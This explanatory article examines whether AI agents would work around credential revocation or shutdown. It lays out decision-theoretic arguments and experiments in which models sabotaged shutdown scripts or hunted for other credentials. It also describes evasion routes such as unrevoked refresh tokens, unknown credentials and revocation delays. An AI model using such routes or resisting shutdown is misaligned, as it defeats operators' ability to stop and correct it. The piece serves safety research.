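# Whether a misbehaving AI agent would try to get around disconnection once it notices its access being removed

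## What it means for an agent to notice disconnection and get around it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Almost everything it does depends on access that someone has given it, so the people who run a misbehaving agent can stop it by taking that access away. They often do this in stages, first revoking a password, then blocking a network connection, then ending the program. The agent might notice the first removal and use its remaining access to find another way to continue.

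Suppose a firm's agent answers customer email and files documents in the firm's cloud storage. The agent starts promising customers refunds that nobody approved, so an administrator revokes its access token for the mailbox. The agent's next attempt to send a message returns an error, but it can still access the cloud files.

The agent's work on that morning's mail, from first instruction to last step, is a *run*. The firm may have many runs of the same model going at once, some with tokens the administrator hasn't touched. The mailbox token is a *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. A careful firm would also keep the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what it can reach, with openings for the mail and files it needs to do its job. A *disconnection* is any removal of what an agent needs to act. The administrator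 carried out a *partial revocation*, because the agent keeps running with the rest of its access. In a *simultaneous shutdown*, the administrator would have removed all of the agent's known access and ended its process at the same moment.

### What reaches the agent

A language model can detect a change in its access only through the text it receives. A surrounding program passes it that text, carries out the tool calls it writes, and adds the results to the text for the next step. An agent "notices" a disconnection when some sign of it appears in the text and affects what the model does next.

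The most common sign is an error message, which may not show why access ended. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using such tokens, gives the same code, "invalid_token", to expired and revoked tokens. It recommends that tokens given to browser-based programs, among others, last an hour or less, so expiry is routine. The email agent may therefore see the same error when a person revokes its access as it would on an ordinary day.

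Other set-ups give the model more information about a failure. According to *KAIJU* (2026), a proposal for a different way of running agents, when ordinary agent software blocks a tool call, the model reads the reason and can rephrase the command, try other tools or test what is allowed. Under the proposed design, the model learns only that a step failed. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, developer documentation for a common way of connecting models to tools, separates errors that the model reads and recovers from, such as a missing record, from errors that go to the surrounding program and that "the model never sees".

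The email agent might also find that "send message" is no longer on its list of available tools, because the Model Context Protocol lets that list change over time and vary with the permissions behind a request. If the network path is blocked instead, a call may never return, which looks much like an outage.

An agent might also learn of its disconnection from a plain-language message, such as an email about its removal that it reads before losing the mailbox, or an order from its operators to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a stop order to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, during a routine server check. None of 20 runs mentioned the order in the final report when it was added to the output of a command, but all 20 did when the same words were placed in the conversation. No run stopped in either condition, while Google's Gemini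 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same setup. These models are too old for the rates to mean much now, but the experiment shows that a model can notice an order without obeying it.

A process can't observe anything after the firm has ended it. On Linux, the kill signal "cannot be caught, blocked, or ignored", according to the Debian manual, so an agent stopped this way produces no further text in which a sign of noticing could appear. Other runs of the same model may still find traces of what happened if the firm has left them running. Some shutdowns are less abrupt. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, first signals a program to finish and then waits 30 seconds by default before killing it, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*. The signal goes to the program around the model, so whether the model learns of it depends on how that program is written.

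### Five responses, and which of them are circumvention

Agents are built to cope with failure. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, list what they commonly do when a tool fails: try again, pick another tool, switch to another packaged procedure, or put together a new sequence of steps. Much of this is what their users want. For a disconnection it helps to sort the possible responses by what the operators have allowed:

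1. The agent stops, or reports the error and waits.
2. It retries the same route. Here that means sending the message again with the same dead token.
3. It takes another route that its operators permit. Perhaps its instructions tell it to leave draft replies in a shared folder whenever the mail is down.
4. It takes a route that they don't permit. It finds an employee's mail password in one of the cloud files, say, and logs in with that.
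5. It acts against the removal itself, for example by issuing itself a new token through an administration page it can still reach, or by disabling the script that is about to end its process.

An *alternative route* is any other way to regain a lost ability. *Circumvention* is using an alternative route that the operators have not permitted to regain what they removed or withheld. Examples are an agent logging in with the employee's password or issuing itself a new token. Disabling the script that would end the process is *shutdown resistance*, which is action by a model that prevents or delays its own shutdown. Stopping, retrying the dead token and leaving drafts in the shared folder are none of these.

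So knowing that an agent "found another way" tells us very little. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to look for another way. In the agent's automatic mode, a check blocks risky actions "while Claude looks for another route", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that each refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. It also describes a real case of an agent trying to route around a block. The agent met an authorization error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking anyone.

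An agent may regain the exact access it was refused without circumventing anything, if the operator has chosen to allow this. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, has a mode in which software identifies and grants the missing permission while the agent keeps retrying, though choosing that mode may be unwise.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that different paths to one goal can touch different resources and have different effects, so "permission for one path need not cover another". Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent may use a second scanner, but it may not upload the report unscanned, even though that would give the user the upload they asked for. If someone has revoked the agent's authority altogether, they count stopping as the correct outcome,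 not as a failure to finish.

Circumvention is harder to identify when no model chooses the route. Suppose the firm's mail program automatically retries through a backup server whenever the main one refuses it, and the message goes out because the backup hasn't yet received notice of the revocation. *RFC 7009* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for revoking tokens, allows for such a delay, during which some servers have recorded the revocation and others haven't. The firm set up the backup for outages, and when it revoked the token it meant to take away email, not just access to one server. The backup was therefore not a permitted route to email at that moment, so using it counts as circumvention under the definition. But if the model saw only a successful send, the episode is evidence about the mail program and doesn't show what the model would have done if it had received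 an error.

Token renewal raises the same problem, probably more often. Jones and Hardt allow a program that receives the "invalid_token" error to request a new token and try again. *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for developers, explains how to do this with a refresh token, a second credential used to obtain new access tokens. A server that revokes an access token may also cancel the refresh token, but Lodderstedt and colleagues leave that optional. If an administrator revokes only the access token, the agent could be back in the mailbox almost at once without any person or model having decided to restore its access. An incident log can therefore serve as evidence about the agent only if it records who or what selected the new route.

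### What the worry needs in order to come true

An agent can get around disconnection only if it notices that its access is being removed, has a reason to continue, still has a usable route, and has time to use it.

An agent can notice disconnection in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the email agent may notice only that a message failed to send, which is enough to make it look for another way to send it. In the stronger sense, it works out that somebody is disconnecting it, which it would have to do to see the loss of its email access as a warning that its file access will go next.

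But an agent that notices it has lost permission may be less likely to act without it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models office-style tasks and, partway through, withdrew an approval or changed another fact that the permission depended on. The instructions said that the agent could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Agents mostly broke this rule when they hadn't been told that something had changed. In 36 runs per model without any signal, the OpenAI model completed the task without authority 25 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 30 times. When a notice arrived with the result of the preparatory step, the counts fell to one and zero. Two open-weight models improved less. Gemma went from 34 to 10 and Qwen from 26 to 15, although in 12 of those 15 runs Qwen had sent off the change before any notice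 could reach it. The study did not test whether agents would get around disconnection, because withdrawing the approval left the technical path open.

An agent can have an ordinary reason to continue, such as an unfinished task. The OpenAI models in Munirathinam's experiment ran about two and a half more commands after the order to halt, which was roughly the rest of the server check. Wanting to finish the check is apparently enough to explain this, without assuming that the models wanted to survive. A more general reason comes from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as continuing to operate, are useful for a wide range of goals.

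Whether an agent has a usable route around disconnection depends more on the firm than on the model. If the cloud files contain no passwords and the sandbox allows no other connections, the agent can't send mail however hard it tries. But it is hard to know that both conditions hold. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a ladder of ways to stop an AI system, from monitoring it up to cutting the electricity. It places network disconnection and credential revocation on the second rung, and says they could fail if the agent holds credentials or accounts "no human knows about". A simultaneous shutdown has the same weakness, because it removes only the access that operators know of. If it also ends every run, however, no agent is left to use the remaining access.

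Time means the interval between the first removal the agent can observe and the last one. An agent can take its next step within seconds, while an administrator who has to sign in to a mail console, a storage console and a server may need several minutes. Some removals also take effect only after a delay. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe access tokens that a service can check without asking the issuer. Such a token keeps working until it expires, even if it has been revoked, unless the service and the issuer have some extra channel between them. The case for removing all access at once rests largely on eliminating this interval.

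### Three questions that are easy to run together

An agent might resist its own shutdown, work around obstacles to its task, or react to the removal of access it had. The email agent case concerns the third behavior, while most of the available evidence is about the first two.

Research on shutdown usually starts from an agent that someone has asked to stop or is about to force to stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when requested in given circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The firm's agent could meet that standard and still log in with the employee's password, because nobody has asked it to shut down and it has only seen an error. *Corrigibility*, a broader notion that Thorstad traces to Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, fits this case better.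 A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and taking away its mailbox is arguably such an attempt, but the agent would still need some way to tell that the error came from one.

Ordinary obstacles differ from disconnection because no one is trying to stop the agent. When a scanner breaks, or the agent asks for a file it was never allowed to open, it may treat the failure as another problem to solve, which much of its training rewards. The results still carry over to disconnection in one important case, when the agent sees the same error for a revoked token as for an expired one. It then has no basis for responding differently, so its habits with ordinary errors are the best available guide to what it will do. Those habits are a much poorer guide once the agent has read that its operators removed the access on purpose.

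To isolate how an agent reacts to losing access, an experimenter would give it some access, remove that access partway through, and compare the result with runs in which the same access merely broke. Part of Santos-Grueiro's study comes close to this. Three of the models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the result to a live system after the owner had quietly withdrawn approval, and the service refused them. In 11 of 12 runs the agents then published to a separate staging area, and in the remaining run the agent stopped. Publishing to the staging area wasn't circumvention, because the instructions named it as the fallback and its owner had approved its use, though it could look like circumvention to an observer who saw only the refusal and the change of target. The experiment doesn't show what the agents would have done without a permitted alternative.

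Real incidents rarely come with a comparison group. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents got around controls and reached the public internet from 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's timeline shows that the company had revoked agent credentials by that date. This sequence fits equally well with agents reacting to lost access or continuing to work around an obstacle they had already been trying to get past.

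## When a goal-directed agent would have reason to resist

The email agent has lost its mailbox but can still open the firm's cloud files. Decision theory, the study of what an agent with given goals and beliefs would choose, can partly answer whether it has a reason to get the mailbox back. Almost all of the relevant theory is about shutdown, so applying it to a revoked credential takes an extra step. Here, saying that an agent has goals and preferences means only that it acts as if it had them.

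### The argument from instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that self-protection is one of them. In a 2008 talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that values only playing chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off.

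Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued in general terms that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, because some means help with many different goals. Self-preservation is one of these means. Any agent with a goal that extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can do more to achieve the goal if it is still around.

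Bostrom adds, however, that because software can copy itself, it may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. This matters when a firm has many runs of one model going. If the email agent's goal is that customers get answers, and another run will answer them, then ending this run doesn't make the goal less likely to be met.

Thorstad sets the argument out in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would have a better chance of achieving its goal if it preserved itself.
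2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects to the move from step 1 to step 2. An agent may have many goals, including respecting what people want, and staying on could help with one goal and hurt another. For example, an email agent that aims both to clear the inbox and to do as its operators wish has a reason to resist disconnection and a reason to accept it. The argument doesn't establish which reason is stronger.

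The best reply is that extra goals protect the operators only if they are the right goals and carry enough weight, and somebody has to make sure of both. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" already allows for this. Gallow (2025), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the argument some independent support, finding that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, rational pursuit of them is biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping those desires. But this bias may be too weak to predict what a given agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends instrumental convergence but says it is more likely to predict behavior when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. An office agent whose mail token has stopped working has no such chance, so predicting its behavior requires knowing its goals and options.

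### From avoiding shutdown to regaining access

The same argument applies to access if "still running" is replaced with "still able to send mail". An agent trying to answer customers will do better with a mailbox than without one, so it has a reason to get the mailbox back. In the talk, Omohundro made a similar point about a system whose makers put barriers around its code to stop it from improving itself. If changing the code would serve its goals, the system will treat the barriers as "problems to solve". *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and observes that a physically restrained person has little of it. Revoking an agent's credential also reduces its power, because it narrows the range of goals the agent can achieve.

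Fewer goals give an agent reason to regain access than to avoid shutdown. Shutdown defeats nearly every goal that requires the agent, while losing its mailbox interferes only with goals that require email. An agent halfway through sorting files may not need the mailbox.

In other respects a partial revocation makes resistance easier. An agent cannot act after it has shut down, so it can resist a shutdown only if it sees it coming. After a partial revocation the agent is still running, so it can respond to the loss without having foreseen it or having any concept of being switched off. The agent may also lose access without being told what the operators want, whereas a request to shut down makes that clear.

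If the agent works out that somebody is disconnecting it, it has a reason to protect its remaining access, and the self-preservation argument applies unchanged.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a design problem: how to build an agent that accepts correction, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist it. Tolerating attempts to alter it or turn it off is only the first of their conditions. As Thorstad lists the others, a corrigible agent:

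- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair safety measures that break;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

To remain correctable, an agent must do more than obey a stop order. An email agent that issued itself a token the administrator didn't know about would undermine the administrator's ability to correct it, even if it would have stopped when told to.

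Soares and colleagues studied agents that try to maximize a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. A designer could add a bonus for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If the bonus is too small, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press, and if it is too large, to press the button itself. A correcting term can balance the two, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as indifference at best, meaning the agent doesn't mind whether it disables the switch or switches itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal met all their requirements, which left the problem "wide-open".

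This kind of balancing would be harder if operators removed only some of the agent's access. They can take away any of dozens of credentials and connections, in any order, and the designer would have to make the agent indifferent to each loss.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled an agent that is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth an amount U to the human, but the robot doesn't know U. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

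Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The human will then block every bad action and allow every good one, so waiting is, on average, at least as good as the robot's best choice on its own. That is, the expected value of max(U, 0) is at least the larger of 0 and the expected value of U. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

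*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

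In the game, a human who flips the switch gives the robot evidence that its plan was bad, but a lightning strike that cuts the power does not. This difference may be the most important feature of the model for a revoked credential. The email agent has a reason to hold back if it thinks the error reflects a person's decision, but if it thinks its token expired, nothing in the model gives it a reason to stop looking for another way in.

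Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. An agent that loses its mailbox but keeps its cloud files is in roughly that position. It might read the customer records and conclude that the replies are still wanted.

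Neth objects that deference depends on assumptions that real agents may not meet. Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the hotel's value anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by half a point. If Alice's answer misstates her true preference with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. If Rob were even more confident, it would stop asking at a lower error rate. Hearing Alice's answer would do Rob no harm if it could then ignore her, but deferring means doing what she says.

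Some agents might not value new information, even when it is free. Neth notes that agents that give extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse it because it might mislead them. An agent that doubts it will update its beliefs correctly can also rationally refuse, and exact updating is often too hard to compute.

Other work describes cases where the guarantee fails. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the agent's model of what is valuable remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, which creates new incentives to disable the switch. The email agent could easily know something its administrator doesn't, such as that an urgent message arrived that morning.

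Making the agent less sure of itself might restore deference, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful to its user. Neth grants that agents may still defer most of the time, but sees no good reason to think that the exceptions would be extremely rare. It is therefore unsafe for a disconnection procedure to rely on the agent's cooperation.

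### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, doesn't assume that the agent is trying to please anyone. The agent faces a shutdown button that a person may press. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it, and each choice changes the probability that the button gets pressed. Thornley's First Theorem covers agents that meet six conditions, roughly as follows:

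- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between two outcomes it likes equally.
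- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent or cause the button press, depending on whether it prefers what it expects to happen without the press or after it. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to a credential, since an agent that expects to do better with access to its mailbox would favor actions that raise its chance of having that access.

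This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and may have a short or a long life, with zero to five discoveries in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is exactly indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must therefore prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. This assumes that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, a condition Thornley is exploring ways to relax.

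The Third Theorem shows why the time and effort that tampering usually takes are poor protection against it. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Agents need some patience to be useful, and more patient agents will give up more to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything, and that a request can change those preferences. For example, a dog may want to eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. People seldom demand a shutdown for no reason, so the demand is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that cares about human wishes may also prefer to comply with a request regardless of the consequences.

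This seems right when the request is clear. It fits Santos-Grueiro's finding that a notice of withdrawn approval almost eliminated unauthorized changes by the OpenAI model and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It is much less reassuring when operators revoke a token silently, because the agent hasn't received a request. The stakes matter too. Thorstad asks whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions threaten an existential catastrophe. An agent that cares at all about people has an enormous reason to stop in that case, but a far weaker reason to stay out of a mailbox.

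Developers could also train agents to dislike tampering, which would break the last of Thornley's conditions, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. If developers reward an agent for not blocking a person's path to the button and the agent stops blocking it, the agent may have learned a general aversion to interference or only an aversion to the methods they tested. In the second case, it could still mislead people, make threats or get another agent to do the blocking. The aversion could also be too weak, lasting throughout training but failing when the agent meets an unusually valuable opportunity. With credentials, an agent might similarly learn not to use an employee's password but still ask a colleague's agent to send the message.

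### Goals that fit the training

Thornley takes an agent's preferences as given, while Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. This set can include goals that nobody intended. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted the training equally well.

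Krakovna and Kramar put such an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Any goal that fits its training and makes shutdown the best choice must assign a high reward to the shutdown state. Swapping that reward with the reward of another state that the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that fits the training equally well, because the agent never visited either state in training. The agent could collect the high reward only once by shutting down, but under the altered goal it can collect it repeatedly by carrying on, so it avoids shutdown.

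If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it, so the share of goals that lead to avoidance is n/(n+1), or 90% when n is nine. The result holds only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, rewards are never negative, the agent has learned one of the compatible goals at random, and nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training.

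Thorstad considers the random draw implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time doesn't become more likely to steal it just because they could steal it, kill it or scare children with it. They apply what they have already learned about theft and snakes. Current models also apply what they have learned to new situations, so one that has learned to honor shutdown requests would probably honor an unfamiliar one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to the earlier theorems of Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramar build: what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

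These are strong objections to the 90% figure, but they don't undermine the narrower lesson from CoinRun that good behavior in training can be consistent with more than one goal. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience with shutdown requests, and supports adding more.

Training often rewards an agent for getting past ordinary failures. If training constrains behavior in new situations, as Thorstad says, the agent may also try to get past a revoked credential that looks like an ordinary failure. It would then need training on which workarounds are allowed, as well as experience with being stopped.

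### A worked example

Suppose that finishing the morning's mail is worth 100 to the email agent, and that stopping is worth 0. After the administrator revokes its token, the agent can leave drafts in the shared folder, which its instructions permit, and the task then has a 0.2 chance of still getting done. It could instead log in with an employee's password, which would work with probability 0.7 but would carry a 0.5 chance of a penalty of 40, whether or not the mail goes out.

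The permitted route is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Circumvention is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 50, so an agent that maximizes expected value will use the password. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that AI aggression depends on the same kind of comparison, between what the AI expects from cooperation and from conflict.

An agent needs only an unfinished task to have a reason to resist. This calculation gives no value to survival, and the figures would be the same if the agent's process were certain to end as soon as the mail was done.

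Changing one assumption at a time gives different choices:

| Situation | Permitted route | Circumvention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 50 | Circumvent |
| Learned aversion worth 60 to going around a denial | 20 | −10 | Permitted route |
| Agent thinks there is only a 30% chance that the task is still wanted | 6 | 1 | Permitted route |
| No unpermitted route would work | 20 | −20 if tried | Permitted route |

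The aversion must be worth more than 30 to change the choice, so 60 leaves some margin, but a valuable enough task would remove it. With the same probabilities, an agent with an aversion of 60 will circumvent disconnection once the task is worth more than 160. This is Thornley's worry that the aversion may not be strong enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes an aversion that no task could outweigh. As quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), it holds that the utility gap that forbids evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than the utilities of tasks.

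In the third row, the agent treats the revocation as evidence that the task may no longer be wanted, as Thorstad and the off-switch game suggest. The row sets the value of an unwanted task at 0, so circumvention is the worse choice whenever the agent puts the chance that the task is still wanted below 40%. If finishing an unwanted task would do harm worth 100, the task's expected value at a 30% chance is −40, and the agent does best to stop without even leaving the drafts. But the agent may instead conclude that the operators still want the mail answered and object only to its using the mailbox. The task then keeps its value, and only an aversion to defying the operators, or a larger penalty, would keep the agent from circumventing the revocation.

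Removing the route works regardless of what the agent values, as long as the agent knows the route is gone. If it wrongly believes that an old password still works, it will try the password and fail. Making the route unreliable can also be enough, because the drafts become the better choice once the agent expects the route to work less than 40% of the time.

Punishment is a weak deterrent here. Even if the agent were certain to suffer the penalty of 40, circumvention would still be worth 30, which is more than the drafts. At even odds of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to make the drafts the better choice. Another option is to improve the permitted route, since drafts with a better than even chance of getting the mail answered would be worth more than using the password.

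### What theory leaves open about actual models

No one can look up these numbers for a real model, and it isn't clear that a real model has them. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that choose optimally and left learned behavior for future work. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal. A model might instead respond to the wording of an error message, or repeat whatever usually worked in training, without comparing its options.

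A model without stable goals could still get around a revocation of access out of habit. It could also stop when a goal-directed agent would have reason to continue, because the denial of access resembles refusals it has learned to respect. Theory can't show how often either would happen.

An agent's behavior alone may not reveal why it resists. In experiments by the research group Palisade, some models kept working after a shutdown warning, and Thorstad thinks unclear instructions explain part of that resistance. Comparing how agents respond to revoked credentials and to credentials that simply stopped working would help separate the possible reasons. If agents worked around the loss of access less often when they learned that a person had revoked it on purpose, they would be treating that decision as a reason to stop. If the rate stayed the same, operators would have to rely on removing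 the other routes to access.

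## Experiments in which models are told that a shutdown is coming

In May 2025 Palisade released the first results of an experiment that warns a model of its own shutdown and leaves it able to interfere. The model works in a sandbox on a short series of easy math problems, running a command to get each new one. After the third problem, it receives a notice that the computer will shut down when the model requests the next. It can request the problem anyway and lose the chance to finish, or it can first use its command line to disable the shutdown.

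Clark gives the counts from 100 runs per model in *Import AI 414*, an issue of his AI research newsletter. When the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times, OpenAI's coding model codex-mini 30 times, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nine times and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times. When the prompt included the words "allow yourself to be shut down", codex-mini still resisted 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once, while all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied.

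The email agent would be in a similar position if it read a message about its removal while all its credentials still worked. So the experiment tests shutdown resistance, not the reaction to losing access. It also gives the model an unusual amount of time, because the shutdown comes only when the model asks for the next problem, and it can take other steps first. An administrator wouldn't wait for a request from the email agent before removing its access.

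*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), first released as a preprint in September 2025, extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. As Thorstad describes the measure, a run counted as resistance if the model answered further problems after the notice. A model that read the shutdown script, considered changing it and then let the shutdown happen would therefore count as complying.

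Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were given no instruction about it. Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks* reports that eight of the thirteen models resisted at least once in 1,000 runs, and six still did when told to allow shutdown.

### How much the instruction mattered

For o3 and GPT-5, one sentence in the user's message was nearly enough. Thorstad puts their rates after an instruction to allow shutdown at 2% and 0%. Grok 4 responded very differently:

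| What the prompt told Grok 4 | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

The highest rate of shutdown resistance in the study, 97%, came from Grok 4 when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the *system prompt*, the standing text in which a developer instructs a model before any user writes to it. The much lower figures that Thorstad gives come from tests with the instruction in the user's message. The instruction's position explains Grok 4's rise from 93% to 97% better than more forceful wording, the explanation given in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, because the most forceful wording nearly eliminated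 resistance when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt.

OpenAI trained o3 to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so putting the shutdown instruction in the developer's system prompt should have reduced resistance, but it increased it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) had reported the same effect in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, an interim report on the experiments, but could not explain it. Some models that resisted generated the explanation that the developer's instructions took priority over the user's. Yet the same model resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, so this explanation was probably made up afterward. The result is awkward for operators because the system prompt is the natural place for a standing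 rule about stopping.

In the interim report, codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests even though its instructions told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished, a result that is easy to overlook beside the later figures for Grok 4. By then the team had made several small changes to the setup that increased resistance, most importantly moving the instruction to the system prompt.

When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown, every model tested resisted substantially more. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the others. More time to reason made little difference to most models, but it more than doubled o4-mini's rate of resistance.

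### Survival, the task or a misunderstanding

The models may have been trying to survive, or only to finish the math problems. They may also have misunderstood the prompt, because it told them to finish the problems and also to let the shutdown happen.

In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran their own version of the experiment to look for the cause. They began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning they could read. They measured compliance much more strictly than Palisade did. A model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, so it failed if it saved its answers first.

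When given no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs, but in Palisade's first tests the same model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism only 9 times in 100. Much of the gap between noncompliance and sabotage is probably milder behavior, such as trying to submit the answers early, save them or read the script. Operators would want to distinguish this behavior from sabotage, since an agent that saves its work before stopping may do no harm.

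An advance instruction to comply raised the compliance rate to 84%. In the remaining runs, Gemini's reasoning was always about finishing the task or at least not losing its progress. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick and part of the real challenge.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda then explicitly told the model that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else. They also told it to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped responding altogether in a mistaken attempt to comply. The model complied in all 1,000 runs, and compliance stayed at 100% when they added that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. With either version of the prompt, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

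The last test used the original instructions again, but the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted here too, so this result counts against the survival explanation. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because once the math is done, the model has no task left to finish and no conflicting instructions to misread.

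A participant in a one-week research program repeated part of Palisade's work with o4-mini. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports that the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own tests of the same model and prompt. It also reports no resistance in 100 runs with the clarified instructions.

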